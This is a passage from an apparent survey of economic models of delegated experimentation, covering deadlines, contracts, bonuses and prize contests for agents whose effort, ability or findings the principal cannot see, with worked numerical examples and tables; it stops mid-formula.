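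The principal can run this rule without asking the agent anything. She tracks what an agent with prior θ* would believe given the work done and the successes so far. The agent may do as he likes until this calibrated belief falls to the cutoff at which he would stop if he were acting alone, which is 0.2 in the example. He must then switch to the safe arm. If only a good arm can succeed, the first success removes the deadline permanently. If a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, each success raises the calibrated belief and postpones the deadline. Guo calls this a sliding deadline and proved it optimal, under the same condition, for a broad class of payoff processes that includes Brownian motion.

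Her example from practice is Google Wave, a well-funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had missed the goal set by executives. It is clear enough that firms use such deadlines, but one case is too little evidence to judge whether their deadlines match those the theory implies.

### When the principal wants to keep her word

Guo's principal commits to her rule at the outset, but under the same condition the rule is time-consistent, meaning that she finds it optimal to continue with it after every history that can arise under the rule.

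If the funder had known only that the average prior was 1/2, she would have stopped the work at time 0.69. By then, however, laboratories with priors below 1/3 have already quit. The average prior of those that remain was 0.57, and 0.69 units of failure lower this to a belief of 0.40. That is above her cutoff of 1/3, so she prefers to let the work continue. At the deadline, every laboratory with a prior above 0.46 is still working. Their average prior was 0.63, and the failures so far have lowered it to exactly 1/3, so she is ready to stop.

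She never gains by extending the deadline. Moderately optimistic laboratories would drop out during the extension, leaving only the most optimistic, but for every type above θ*, the time that type would choose is longer than she wants for the group of types at or above it. She also has no reason to break the rule when a laboratory quits early. Quitting reveals that its belief has fallen to 0.2, and she would have liked it to stop sooner, so she does not want it to resume.

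If the agent wants to stop too early, the principal can't rely on time in this way. Suppose the tastes in the running example are reversed, with an η of 1 for the laboratory and 2 for the funder. The laboratory wants to quit when its belief reaches 1/3. Its request to quit reveals this belief, and the funder would then like it to continue until the belief reaches 1/5, which takes another seven years. Unless she has bound herself in advance, she will refuse permission, and a laboratory that foresees this will not report its belief honestly. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that Guo also studied this case and found the optimal rule to be time-inconsistent.

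Hörner and Skrzypacz isolate the reason in a simpler model. An adviser knows the best moment t for some action, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker wants to act at t. If the adviser prefers t + b, the best rule with commitment lets him choose any moment up to 1 − b. The decision-maker can follow this rule without commitment, because her preferred moment has passed by the time he tells her to act. If he prefers t − b instead, she learns from his advice to act that she should wait for b longer, and she will. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that in this case, without randomisation or messages back to the adviser, she does no better than if past moments remained available.

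They describe the same asymmetry in work by Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko on when to make an irreversible investment. Everyone sees a randomly moving signal of the project's value, but only the agent knows how the signal translates into profit. If he wants to invest later than the principal does, she can keep the decision and follow his advice, and she does as well as if she had delegated it. If he wants to invest earlier than she does, his advice becomes coarse and she does better by delegating.

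A deadline can also do harm if the decision-maker has not committed to it. In Honryo (2026), *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, a decision-maker evaluates a privately informed agent while evidence arrives at random and weak candidates gradually drop out. Imposing such a deadline strictly lowers her payoff. Guo's result therefore depends on its setting, and a funder may not want to enforce every deadline.

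### When only the agent sees the results

The laboratory in Guo's model knows more than the funder at the start, but both see the same results from then on. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies the opposite case, in which the principal and agent begin with the same belief about a project but only the agent observes later signals about it. The principal decides when to make an irreversible investment, which ends the learning. A good project produces a conclusive good signal at rate λ₁, and a bad project produces a conclusive bad signal at a lower rate λ₀, so the agent grows more pessimistic until a signal arrives.

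Both parties gain if they invest in a good project and lose if they invest in a bad one. The agent's ratio of gain to loss is higher than the principal's, so at the initial belief he would invest immediately, while the principal would wait for a good signal. Escobar and Zhang's examples are a manager who wants to make an acquisition and a drug company that wants its product approved.

If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported a good signal, the agent would report one on the first day even if he had not received it. She therefore has to delay investment even after a true report, when both would gain from investing at once. The delay also has to shrink over time. Suppose a good signal reported today leads to investment in five days, and one reported tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after that. An agent who has received no signal and waits until tomorrow to lie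 postpones the investment by only half a day, but gains a full day in which he might receive a bad signal and avoid a mistake.

Let p be the belief of an agent who has heard nothing, W his gain from a good investment and ω his loss from a bad one. Let τ(t) be the date of investment if he reports a good signal at time t. By waiting a little longer before he lies, he avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)λ₀ω per unit of time, but postponing the investment costs him rτ′(t)(pW − (1 − p)ω). In the optimal contract these are equal, so

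τ′(t) = λ₀(1 − p)ω / (r[pW − (1 − p)ω]).

As long as the agent would rather invest at once than wait for a good signal, this slope is below 1, so the delay keeps shrinking. Once he is pessimistic enough to want to wait, his interests match the principal's and she no longer has to delay.

Under the optimal contract, the principal either sets a deadline and invests when it arrives unless the agent has reported a bad signal, or sets no deadline and invests only after a good signal. A later deadline lets the agent learn more, but to keep the agent honest, the principal must wait longer to act on anything the agent learns before then.

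An example in Escobar and Zhang (2019), the working version of *Delegating Learning*, has λ₁ = 5, λ₀ = 4.8, r = 0.03 and an initial belief of 0.8. The agent gains 1,800 from a good investment and loses 10 from a bad one, while the principal gains 480 or loses 120.

| Principal's plan | Delay if a good signal arrives at the start | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Invest immediately | none | 360 |
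| Deadline at 0.5 | 0.38 | 377 |
| Deadline at 2.4 | 1.71 | 364 |
| No deadline | 3.61 | 344 |

If the principal could see the signals herself, she would get 382. She comes close to this with the short deadline, because the agent has discovered 91% of bad projects by then. Without a deadline, she never invests in a bad project, but she has to wait so long to invest in good ones that she would do better to invest immediately.

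Escobar and Zhang show that a deadline is better when either party's gain is large relative to the loss, and that having no deadline is better when the gain is relatively small. A board that could partly reverse an acquisition should set a short deadline and buy unless it hears bad news. A drug regulator faces a very large loss if it approves a harmful drug, so it should review for a long time and approve only on good news, even though this also delays good drugs. Payments would remove the problem in Escobar and Zhang's model, because the two parties start with the same information. In Guo's model, the principal sees the success herself, so she never has to delay a project that is known to be good.

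### When the agent can walk away

An agent who bears much of the cost of a trial may need a reason to continue. In McClellan (2022), *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, a regulator decides whether to approve a drug based on trials that a company runs and can end at any time. Both see the evidence, which follows a Brownian motion that drifts upwards if the drug is good and downwards if it is bad. Testing costs the company more than it costs the regulator, and the company is keener on approval. The regulator can commit to an approval rule but cannot pay the company.

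If the regulator ran the trials herself, she would approve the drug when the evidence reached a fixed upper threshold and reject it when the evidence reached a fixed lower one. Fixed thresholds are no longer optimal when a company runs the trials. If the evidence is so poor that the company is about to quit, which would leave the regulator with nothing, she can lower the approval threshold to a level where approval is still worthwhile for her. The company will then continue the trials, and she may still approve a good drug.

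McClellan proved that the best rule keeps the approval threshold constant until the evidence falls to the point where the company would quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep the company from quitting. If the evidence improves, she leaves the threshold where it is. The threshold therefore depends only on the lowest point the evidence has reached. At some level of evidence, lowering the threshold further would be worse for her than rejecting the drug, so she rejects it. McClellan also found an equilibrium with the same outcome in which the regulator has no commitment power.

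The theory predicts that regulators make more mistakes in approving drugs that took a long time to test. This pattern would be hard to use as evidence for the theory because, as McClellan notes, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki found a similar one for a single decision-maker, with no company involved, when a project's quality can take many values.

The company may also know something before the trials begin, for example from animal tests. The regulator would like to give an optimistic company a lower approval threshold, but a pessimistic one would then claim to be optimistic. If the optimistic type is confident enough, the regulator can separate the two with a fast track. A company that reports optimism gets a low initial threshold, which stays fixed unless the evidence falls to a failure level. If it does, the company can continue, but the threshold jumps up. The threshold then comes down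 again as the evidence reaches further lows.

The jump also hurts the regulator, because it raises the standard above the level she would otherwise choose. But a pessimistic company thinks the evidence is more likely to fall far enough to trigger the jump, so the jump deters it from lying more than it hurts an honest optimist. The regulator uses this waste as a substitute for payments, whereas Guo's principal doesn't need to waste anything under her condition. McClellan argues that standards that loosen over time and fast tracks match features of real drug approval that models with a single decision-maker don't explain.

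### A succession of agents

In a model by Liu and Zhong, which Liu (2024) summarises in *CV Zixian Liu*, a long-lived principal delegates to a series of agents who each stay for one period. Each agent cares only about his own period, so the principal has more reason to experiment than any agent does. There are two types of agent. Everybody knows the success rate of one type, but the other's may be high or low, and the parties can find out which only by experimenting.

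Liu and Zhong consider only policies that specify when to stop. A new agent arrives each period and privately knows the current conditions, which are drawn afresh each period. Liu and Zhong find that experimentation tends to cycle through phases of interest, abandonment and revival. As in Guo's model, the principal gets too much experimentation in some circumstances and too little in others, although here the agents are the ones who undervalue information.

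### Managers and workers in the laboratory

All these rules depend on the principal using restrictions sensibly when she has them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested whether principals do so with 466 people at the University of Amsterdam in two waves, the first in 2014. Their game involves a single decision and no learning about arms, so it tests restricting an informed agent but not the sliding deadline.

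In an experiment, a manager and a worker have to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four states holds. Both prefer A in the first state, B in the second and C in the third. In the fourth, A gives the manager 120 points and the worker 10, B gives each of them 80, and C gives the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager can either let the worker choose among the projects she permits or make the choice herself after he sends her a message, which may be false. The experimenters varied q, the probability that the state is one of the first three.

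With q = 0.6, the manager can expect 60 points if she lets the worker choose freely, 70 if she rules out C and 64 if she permits only A, so ruling out C is the best restriction. With q = 0.75 she should permit everything, and with q = 0.4 only A. At q = 0.6, communication can in theory bring her even more, about 75 points, in an equilibrium where both sides randomise.

| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
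|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who permitted all three projects | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Managers who permitted two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Managers who permitted one | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Link between state and message (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Link between message and project (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Managers who kept the decision when they could choose | 63% | 65% | 71% |

The first three rows come from rounds in which managers had to delegate. These managers tightened their restrictions as conflict became more likely, much as the theory predicts, although at q = 0.4 more than half still permitted more than they should have. Some restriction was clearly necessary, because workers who had a free choice in the conflict state took project C between 75% and 87% of the time.

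Workers who sent messages almost always told the truth when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, they admitted it or withheld advice in only 2% to 12% of cases. In theory, messages should carry no information at q = 0.4, but they were quite informative. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of managers who take messages at face value may be enough to explain this, because they give strategic workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

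When managers could choose between the two arrangements, most kept the decision at every value of q, and the differences across the columns are not statistically significant. Keeping it was not obviously a mistake, because in the rounds with an imposed arrangement, communication helped managers significantly more than delegation did at q = 0.6, with no significant difference at the other two values. In the second wave, some rounds offered only full delegation as the alternative to communication, and managers chose it in 15% of cases at q = 0.6 and 6% at q = 0.4. So the option to restrict the worker made managers considerably more willing to delegate.

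The managers in this experiment knew the probability of each state, just as Guo's principal knows how common each type is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. It studies a one-off choice of a number, where the agent always wants a number higher than the principal's ideal by b. If the principal's ideal lies between 0 and 1 and b is 1/2, any fixed set of permitted actions leaves a worst-case squared error of at least 0.25. The best randomised rule reduces this to about 0.17 by always permitting one default action, always excluding the actions just above it, and sometimes permitting a higher range with random limits. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), a precursor that the later paper absorbed, allows the disagreement to vary with the state. Where the disagreement is small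 enough, the agent gets the action he wants.

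## Paying for success when effort and ability are hidden

Guo's deadline works because the funder can see how the laboratory divides its time. If she can see only whether the project succeeds, the laboratory can idle until the deadline and blame the failure on the project. She then has to pay for success, and pay more than the work costs, because the laboratory learns while it works.

### Why learning makes effort expensive

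Suppose a project is good with probability 1/2. In each period the laboratory can run one trial at a cost of 1, and the funder cannot observe whether it does. A trial of a good project succeeds half the time, and a bad project never succeeds. The first success ends the project and is worth 8 to the funder, but nothing in itself to the laboratory. Neither side discounts the future.

The first trial succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, the belief that the project is good falls to 1/3, so a second trial succeeds with probability 1/6. After two failures the belief is 1/5, and a third trial would bring in 0.8 on average, less than it costs. The first best is therefore to stop after two trials, which produces an average surplus of 1.25.

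Suppose limited liability prevents the funder from taking money from the laboratory, so she can only promise bonuses. A bonus of 4 for a success in the first period and 6 for one in the second would exactly cover the costs of a laboratory that works in both. But the laboratory would do better to idle in the first period. Its belief would still be 1/2, so its chance of earning the 6 in the second period would be 1/4 rather than 1/6, and it would gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average.

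To remove the temptation, the funder must let the laboratory gain 0.5 from working in the first period. The first bonus b must satisfy b/4 − 1 = 0.5, so it is also 6. The laboratory now earns a rent of 0.5 because only it would know if it had idled, even though it knew no more than the funder at the start.

| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a success | 4 | 6 in either period |
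| Chance of success | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Surplus | 1 | 1.25 |
| Laboratory's rent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Funder's payoff | 1 | 0.75 |

The funder prefers to stop after one trial. A second trial is worth its cost whenever a success is worth more than 6, but she will pay for it only if a success is worth more than 10, because the prospect of a second trial makes the first more expensive. Economists call hidden effort moral hazard. When idling today improves the agent's prospects tomorrow, as it does here, they call it dynamic moral hazard.

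### Removing one of the two problems

The funder could avoid this loss if she could charge a fee. She could sell the project to the laboratory for 1.25 and promise to pay the full 8 for a success in either of the first two periods. The laboratory would then bear all the costs and receive all the benefits of its work, so it would try twice. It would break even on average, and the funder would keep the whole surplus.

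Halac and colleagues allow such fees and add hidden ability. Their agent privately knows whether his ability is high or low, which determines how often his trials of a good project succeed. The principal offers him a choice of two contracts, each specifying a final date, an upfront payment in either direction, and payments that depend on whether and when a success arrives. She can commit to these terms at the start.

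Let λ be the chance that a trial of a good project succeeds, v the value of a success and c the cost of a trial. After t − 1 failures, an initial belief β₀ has fallen to

β_t = β₀(1 − λ)^(t−1) / (β₀(1 − λ)^(t−1) + 1 − β₀),

and the first best is to continue as long as β_tλv is at least c. More able agents should not always try for longer. With the numbers above, a laboratory with λ = 0.3 should try once and one with λ = 0.5 twice, but one with λ = 0.9 should again try only once. Its first trial is very likely to succeed if the project is good, so a single failure leaves only a 9% chance that it is.

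Halac and colleagues proved that the principal gets the first best and keeps all the surplus if she can observe either the agent's ability or his effort. If she can observe ability, she sells him the project at a price set for his type. If she can observe effort, she pays him his cost for each trial and nothing for success. He then breaks even whatever type he claims to be, so he has no reason to lie. She can therefore set the efficient stopping date for each type.

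### Why low-ability agents stop too early

Neither solution works when both ability and effort are hidden. Suppose λ is 0.5 for 60% of laboratories and 0.4 for the rest. Both kinds should try twice, which yields a surplus of 1.25 for a high-ability laboratory and 0.76 for a low-ability one. If the funder offers to sell the project for 0.76, every laboratory will claim to have low ability.

She can't stop this by making the low-ability contract riskier. A high-ability laboratory that works 80% of the time succeeds as often as a low-ability one that always works, and it spends less on trials, so it earns more from the contract whatever the contract pays. She can reduce this rent only by shortening the low-ability laboratory's contract.

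The table shows her options. In each case, the low-ability laboratory gets the smallest bonus that keeps it working and pays a fee that leaves it with nothing on average.

| Trials allowed to a low-ability laboratory | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its bonus for a success | none | 5 | 6.67 |
| Its upfront fee | none | 0 | 0.33 |
| Surplus it produces | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Rent of a high-ability laboratory | 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
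| Funder's expected payoff | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The funder allows low-ability laboratories only one trial. A second trial would add 0.16 to the surplus from each of them but raise the rent of each high-ability laboratory by 0.17, and there are more high-ability laboratories. High-ability laboratories still try twice. They pay a fee of 1 and receive 8 for a success, which leaves them with the 0.25 they could get by claiming low ability. A low-ability laboratory that took this contract would lose 0.24 on average, so deterring it from claiming high ability costs the funder nothing. The funder's payoff is 0.21 below the first best. About 70% of this shortfall is rent, and the rest is the surplus lost from the trials that low-ability laboratories do not run.

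Halac and colleagues found that the high-ability agent works for exactly as long as he should, while the low-ability agent never works too long and usually stops too early. If periods are very short, the low-ability agent always stops too early.

A better pool of agents can therefore produce fewer successes, so a low success rate is poor evidence that the agents have low ability. If 40% of the laboratories in the example had high ability, the funder would let the others try twice, and 34.2% of all projects would succeed. When 60% have high ability, she limits the others to one trial, and the success rate falls to 30.5%.

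The early stop also depends on learning. If everyone knew the project was good, each further trial would be worth as much as the last. Halac and colleagues show that the principal would then either exclude the low-ability agent or, given a long enough horizon, let him work until the end. The low-ability agent is much more likely than the high-ability one to still have no success late in the project, so cutting the last periods would lose more surplus than it saved in rent.

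The proof is difficult because a high-ability agent who takes the low-ability contract may not work throughout. He succeeds more often at any given belief, but each failure also makes him more pessimistic. After enough failures, he may be less willing to work than a low-ability agent. In one three-period example, he does best to work in the first and third periods and idle in the second. This is why Halac and colleagues could work out the exact contracts only when high-ability agents should try for longer or when nobody discounts the future. Their result on stopping dates holds in every case.

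### Bonuses that depend on the date

With discounting, the bonus in the low-ability contract rises over time. If T is the last period and δ the discount factor, then

b_T = c / (β_Tλ) and b_t = (1 − δ)c / (β_tλ) + δb_{t+1} in earlier periods.

At each date the agent is indifferent between working and idling. Any larger bonus would only add to the rent of a high-ability agent who took the contract. For the project in the opening example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses would be 5.8 and then 6.

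The agent is paid more for a later success because he has grown more pessimistic by then and needs a larger reward to continue. The increase does not tempt him to hide an early success, because 6 a period later has a present value of 5.4, less than the 5.8 he can get today. Halac and colleagues confirm that their contracts work just as well when the agent alone sees a success and can choose when to prove it.

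The principal can create the same incentives with penalties. She pays the agent in advance, then charges him 0.4 if he fails in the first period and 6 if he fails in the second. A success in the first period saves him both penalties, which have a present value of 5.8. Halac and colleagues compare this to a publisher's advance, which an author must return if he never delivers the book. The two schemes differ in practice because the agent would quit early under the penalties if he could, but always has something to gain by staying under the bonuses.

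Halac and colleagues' example of bonuses is contract farming, in which a company sells new seed to farmers and agrees to buy back the crop at set prices. They also discuss a field experiment by Jack and colleagues in Zambia, where farmers who planted a certain kind of tree received a payment if the trees survived for a year. A year later, 35% of the farmers who had paid for their seedlings had no trees left. Halac and colleagues suggest that rewards spread over several dates could improve on this, but the experiment did not include them.

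### When the agent cannot pay

Removing one problem is enough only if the funder can charge a fee. In the opening example, the laboratory's ability was not hidden, but the funder still cut the project from two trials to one because she could not charge the laboratory for it. A small laboratory or a poor farmer often cannot pay in advance for a project that will probably fail.

Halac and colleagues also studied limited liability, assuming that high-ability agents should experiment for longer than low-ability ones and that nobody discounts. Both types now earn a rent if the principal has both of them experiment, and both typically stop too early. The low-ability agent still never works for longer than the high-ability one, and neither works past the efficient date. To keep an agent working that long, the principal would have to offer more for a success than it is worth to her, and she could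 not recover the difference through a fee.

### When the principal cannot commit

The funder in the opening example gains from promising to stop after one trial. Suppose she cannot make that promise and can set only the current period's bonus. If the first trial fails, she will want a second, because she can pay 6 for a success worth 8. The laboratory foresees this and will not work in the first period for less than 6. Delaying the first trial would not help her, since she would still want a second one after it. Without the promise, her payoff falls from 1 to 0.75, the laboratory gains 0.5, and the total surplus rises to the first-best level.

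*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) studies an entrepreneur who controls an investor's money and can divert it to himself instead of spending it on a research project of uncertain promise. The paper compares relationship financing, in which the investor can observe how he uses the money, with arm's-length financing, in which she cannot. In both cases, funding stops earlier than is efficient. The investor releases money more and more slowly under relationship financing and faster and faster under arm's-length financing.

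The investor may be better off not observing the entrepreneur. If she sees him divert the money, she learns nothing bad about the project, so she will be tempted to fund it again, and he knows this. At arm's length, she can't see the diversion, so she takes the missing result for a failure and moves closer to ending the project. Diverting the money therefore hurts his own prospects. But in this arrangement she has to leave him the kind of rent that the laboratory earned because it could idle unseen.

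*Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) counts Hörner and Samuelson's 2013 model among those in which an agent with no private information at the start earns a rent solely because its behaviour is hidden. It adds that Bhaskar and Mailath obtained the same kind of rent with a principal who can use only short-term contracts.

### Findings that only the agent sees

In these models, the agent learns only from successes and failures, which the principal also sees. Scientists often learn something before they succeed or fail, for instance from a promising microscope reading that only they can interpret. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, asks whether scientists' pay should depend on what they report about such findings.

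In Li's model, a bad project can succeed, but so rarely that only good projects are worth the effort. Work on a good project may also produce a finding, which brings in no money but proves that the project is good. Only the agent sees his effort and the finding. The principal can commit, but limited liability prevents her from charging the agent fees. She may use bonuses, wages, severance pay and payments for reports, all of which may depend on whether and when the agent reports a finding.

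In Li's main example, a period of work costs 1, a success is worth 8 and the project is good with probability 3/4. Each period of work brings a success with probability 1/2 if the project is good and 1/10 if it is bad. Each period of work on a good project also brings a finding with probability 1/10. There is no discounting.

Suppose first that everyone can see a finding. An agent who has one knows his chance of success is 1/2, so a bonus of 2 covers his cost, and the principal keeps offering it until he succeeds. An agent without a finding grows more pessimistic with each period that produces nothing. To keep him working for three periods, the principal has to offer him a bonus of 3.68 in each, for the same reason as in the opening example. After that she lets him stop.

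If only the agent sees the finding, this contract gives him a reason to hide it. If he reports a finding from the first period, he gets bonuses of 2, which leave him no gain. If he hides it, he can work for a bonus of 3.68 in each of the next two periods with a success rate of 1/2, and he gains 1.26 on average. The contract must therefore satisfy what Li calls the no-concealing constraint, which requires that an agent with a finding earn at least as much by reporting it as by hiding it and working for the bonuses meant for agents who have found nothing.

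| Bonus for a success in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees findings, none so far | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 2 |
| Everyone sees findings, after the first one | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the agent sees findings | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 |

The last row is the optimal contract for private findings. It pays by date alone and does not require the agent to report anything. Li proved that the principal would gain nothing by making the agent's pay depend on his reports.

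The principal must decide how to divide the agent's pay between a success and a finding. An agent who has secretly idled is more optimistic about the project than an honest agent, so he expects more findings for every success. An agent who is hiding a finding can report it whenever he likes, unless he succeeds first. Both therefore value pay after a report more highly, relative to pay for success, than an honest agent does. To discourage both, the principal cuts the pay after a report until an agent with a finding is just willing to disclose it. He then earns exactly what he would earn by keeping quiet, so she can let him keep quiet. One list of bonuses is enough for all agents with a finding, because they all know that the project is good and value the remaining bonuses equally.

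The bonuses rise during the first three periods, which Li calls the research stage. An agent who obtains a finding in the first period can expect to gain 1.23 from the later bonuses. A finding is worth 0.84 to him in the second period and nothing in the third, because the bonus then drops to 2. The hope of a finding motivates him most at the start, so the principal can offer smaller bonuses early on. In the development stage that follows, a bonus of 2 is enough to motivate only an agent with a finding, so the principal learns who has one by seeing who is still willing to work.

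The arrangement depends on the agent's ability to conceal a finding, but not on his ability to invent one. Li shows that the same contract remains optimal if findings come with hard evidence, such as a laboratory record, and that the principal gains nothing from such evidence.

### When privacy hurts both sides

In the example, privacy raises the agent's expected gain from 0.616 to 0.618 and lowers the principal's payoff, about 3.34, by the same small amount. In general, privacy lowers her payoff if the research stage would last more than two periods with public findings, and otherwise doesn't affect it.

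If the research stage keeps its length, the agent gains what the principal loses when his findings are private. But the rents he can earn after a private finding make a long research stage more expensive, and the principal may shorten it. In another of Li's examples, privacy leads her to cut the stage from six periods to five and the agent's expected payoff falls from 0.35 to 0.21, so both would be better off if he could not hide what he finds.

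More informative work can also hurt both the principal and the agent. When work is more likely to produce a finding, working without one is stronger evidence against the project, so an agent who idles preserves more optimism. In one case, Li raises the chance of a finding on a good project from 35% to 40% per period. This increases the first-best surplus slightly, but the principal cuts the research stage from three periods to two. When findings are private, the agent's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.08 and the principal's falls from 2.245 to 2.240.

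Reports are even less useful to a principal who cannot commit, because she would cut the bonus as soon as she heard of a finding. Li finds that, for some parameters, equilibrium need not involve any reports.

The contract is less robust in other respects. If the agent can also hide a success and nobody discounts, rising bonuses would lead him to withhold an early success until the bonus peaked. For a research stage of given length, the principal then does best with bonuses that never rise, although she can still set them by date alone. If a finding is good news but not proof, contracts that use reports can do better, but their advantage vanishes as the finding approaches proof.

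Li compares the result with the US National Institutes of Health, which use required annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally set the amount for each year when they first make the award. The resemblance is only partial, because these amounts are research budgets, not bonuses for success. An agency might also fix them in advance simply because that is easier to administer.

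### When failure should earn a reward

In the models so far, the agent earns rent only through success, which makes sense when failure may mean that he was idle. Khalil and colleagues show that a principal may also want to reward failure if the agent has to do something useful afterwards. In their model, an agent first runs experiments to learn whether the cost of production is low, and then produces whatever the result. A success proves that the cost is low. The agent's type is his prior belief that the cost is low, which may be optimistic or pessimistic. The principal sees neither his type nor his effort, and she must cover the production cost that an honest agent would expect.

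The agent now benefits from idling in two ways. As before, he stays more optimistic about later experiments. If the experiments end without a success, the principal also overestimates his production cost and overpays him for producing.

The second benefit can lead a pessimistic agent to pretend to be an optimist. Suppose the optimist initially puts the chance of a low cost at 30%, the pessimist puts it at 20%, and an experiment detects a low cost 90% of the time when the cost is low. After one failed experiment, an honest optimist would put the chance at 4%, and the principal would set the production payment accordingly. A pessimist who claimed to be an optimist and then idled would still put it at 20%, so he would expect to produce for less than she pays him. An optimist can gain by lying too, because after the same failures he expects lower costs than a pessimist does.

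The principal then has to pay both types to tell the truth, and she rewards each for the outcome that is more likely for him. The optimist gets his extra pay after a success. The pessimist gets some of his after a failure, but only if he fails in every period up to the last, because an optimist posing as a pessimist is less likely to get that far. This is expensive because she also has to raise the pessimist's bonus for success in every earlier period to keep him working. He still earns more from success than from failure.

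Khalil and colleagues find that the principal should reward failure only if both types would otherwise lie. She should do so if experiments are very accurate and even the optimist thinks a low cost is unlikely. Neither type is tempted to lie when, for instance, experiments are inaccurate and effort is costly, because each already earns so much for working that it doesn't want the other's contract. The principal then rewards only success, and both types experiment too little.

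The rewards for failure can accompany too much experimentation, which never happens in the model of Halac and colleagues. A longer series of failures brings the two types' beliefs closer together, so an optimist gains less by posing as a pessimist. If effort is a small enough burden on the agent, the principal therefore has the pessimist experiment for longer than is efficient. She stops the optimist too early, because a pessimist posing as an optimist has less to exploit when the series of failures is shorter.

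She could also hire one agent to experiment and another to produce. This removes the second benefit of idling, and it is the better choice when hidden effort is the main problem. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a drug company that hires a research organisation to run its trials. If hidden beliefs matter more, a single agent may be better, because the rent she must pay him for honesty can also motivate his work. They suggest that this is why the same surgeon usually diagnoses and operates, although there are obvious medical reasons too.

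Khalil and colleagues cite another reason to reward failure. In a two-period model by Manso, a reward for early failure encourages an agent to try a riskier method instead of a familiar one. In a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso, a combination of rewards for failure and success was effective in motivating innovation. This result supports Manso's explanation more directly than that of Khalil and colleagues, which depends on agents who differ in what they privately believe.

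## Prizes and disclosure for several agents on one project

A funder may put several laboratories on the same uncertain project without being able to see how hard they work. Each laboratory's effort then also depends on what it believes the others have done and found. So besides paying for success, the funder can choose how to split the reward among the laboratories and what to tell each one about the others.

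### A team with one breakthrough

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team whose members all gain from a single breakthrough, such as co-authors working on a proof in different cities. Each member bears the cost of his own effort, which the others can't see. As soon as one succeeds, they all know it, the project ends and each receives the same benefit v.

Suppose a unit of effort costs c and leads to success at rate λ if the project is good. At belief p, a unit of effort is worth pλv − c to the member who supplies it. If he postpones it, he loses interest on that gain at rate r. But the others, who supply total effort U, may succeed in the meantime, and then he gets v without having to pay c. He is willing to work part-time only if the two effects balance:

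pλUc = r(pλv − c).

As failures lower p, U falls and reaches zero at p = c/(λv), where someone working alone would stop. The members therefore work less and less but never stop completely. With n identical members, total effort is nU/(n − 1). At any belief where they work part-time, ten members together do just over half as much work as two. Bonatti and Hörner found that the delay before a success grows with the size of the team.

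For example, two laboratories might share a project with a prior of 1/2, λ = 1 per year and a discount rate of 10% a year. A year's work costs 1, and a breakthrough is worth 4 to each laboratory. Each starts by spending only a fifth of its time on the project, although their joint payoff would be highest if both worked full time until the belief fell to 1/8.

Letting the laboratories observe each other's effort can reduce how much they work. Suppose one laboratory visibly takes a month off. The other sees that less work has failed than it expected, so it stays more optimistic and works harder later, which benefits the idle laboratory. If the month off is hidden, the other laboratory becomes pessimistic as quickly as if both had worked. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the symmetric equilibrium therefore has more effort when effort is hidden. This comparison leaves out the punishments for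 idleness that are possible when effort is observed. The effect reverses when the only news is of breakdowns, because seeing one laboratory idle then leaves the others less confident than if it had worked without a breakdown.

A deadline works better because it stops members from postponing work in the hope that someone else will succeed first. In the example, 0.436 years is the longest deadline at which both laboratories work full time until the end.

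| | No deadline | Deadline at 0.436 | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the project at the start | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a breakthrough if the project is good | 67% | 58% | 86% |
| Payoff per laboratory | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The deadline makes the laboratories work faster but lowers their chance of a breakthrough, and in this case the net gain is very small. It stops them from procrastinating, but each laboratory still ignores how much its success would benefit the other.

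Deadlines can also affect what colleagues tell each other. In *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014), partners privately learn whether their own efforts have succeeded. They free-ride when the deadline is far away, but as it gets close, those who have succeeded keep quiet so that their partners stay motivated. Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya (2020) found in *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* that restricting a team's access to feedback on its progress can also raise effort.

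### Two ways to run a contest

A principal who offers a prize can use this kind of silence herself. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies contests such as the one Netflix announced in 2006, which offered $1 million for better film recommendations. In the model, the principal benefits only from the first success, the contestants care only about the prize w, and nobody discounts the future. Only the principal and the contestant who succeeds can see a success.

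The obvious design is a public winner-takes-all contest, in which she announces the first success immediately and gives that contestant the whole prize. Everyone then learns from everyone's failures, and each agent works as long as

pλw ≥ c.

All the agents, however many there are, stop working when their shared belief p falls to c/(λw). No other way of splitting the prize in a public contest can keep anyone working below that belief, because no agent can win more than w.

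In a hidden equal-sharing contest, the principal says nothing until a deadline and then divides the prize equally among all who have succeeded. An agent now learns only from his own failures. Let q = e^(−λT) be the probability that an agent who works until time T on a good project has no success. With one rival, an agent who succeeds gets the whole prize if the rival fails and half if he does not, so his expected share is q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2. With N contestants it is (1 − q^N)/(N(1 − q)). If p₀ is the prior, each agent works until

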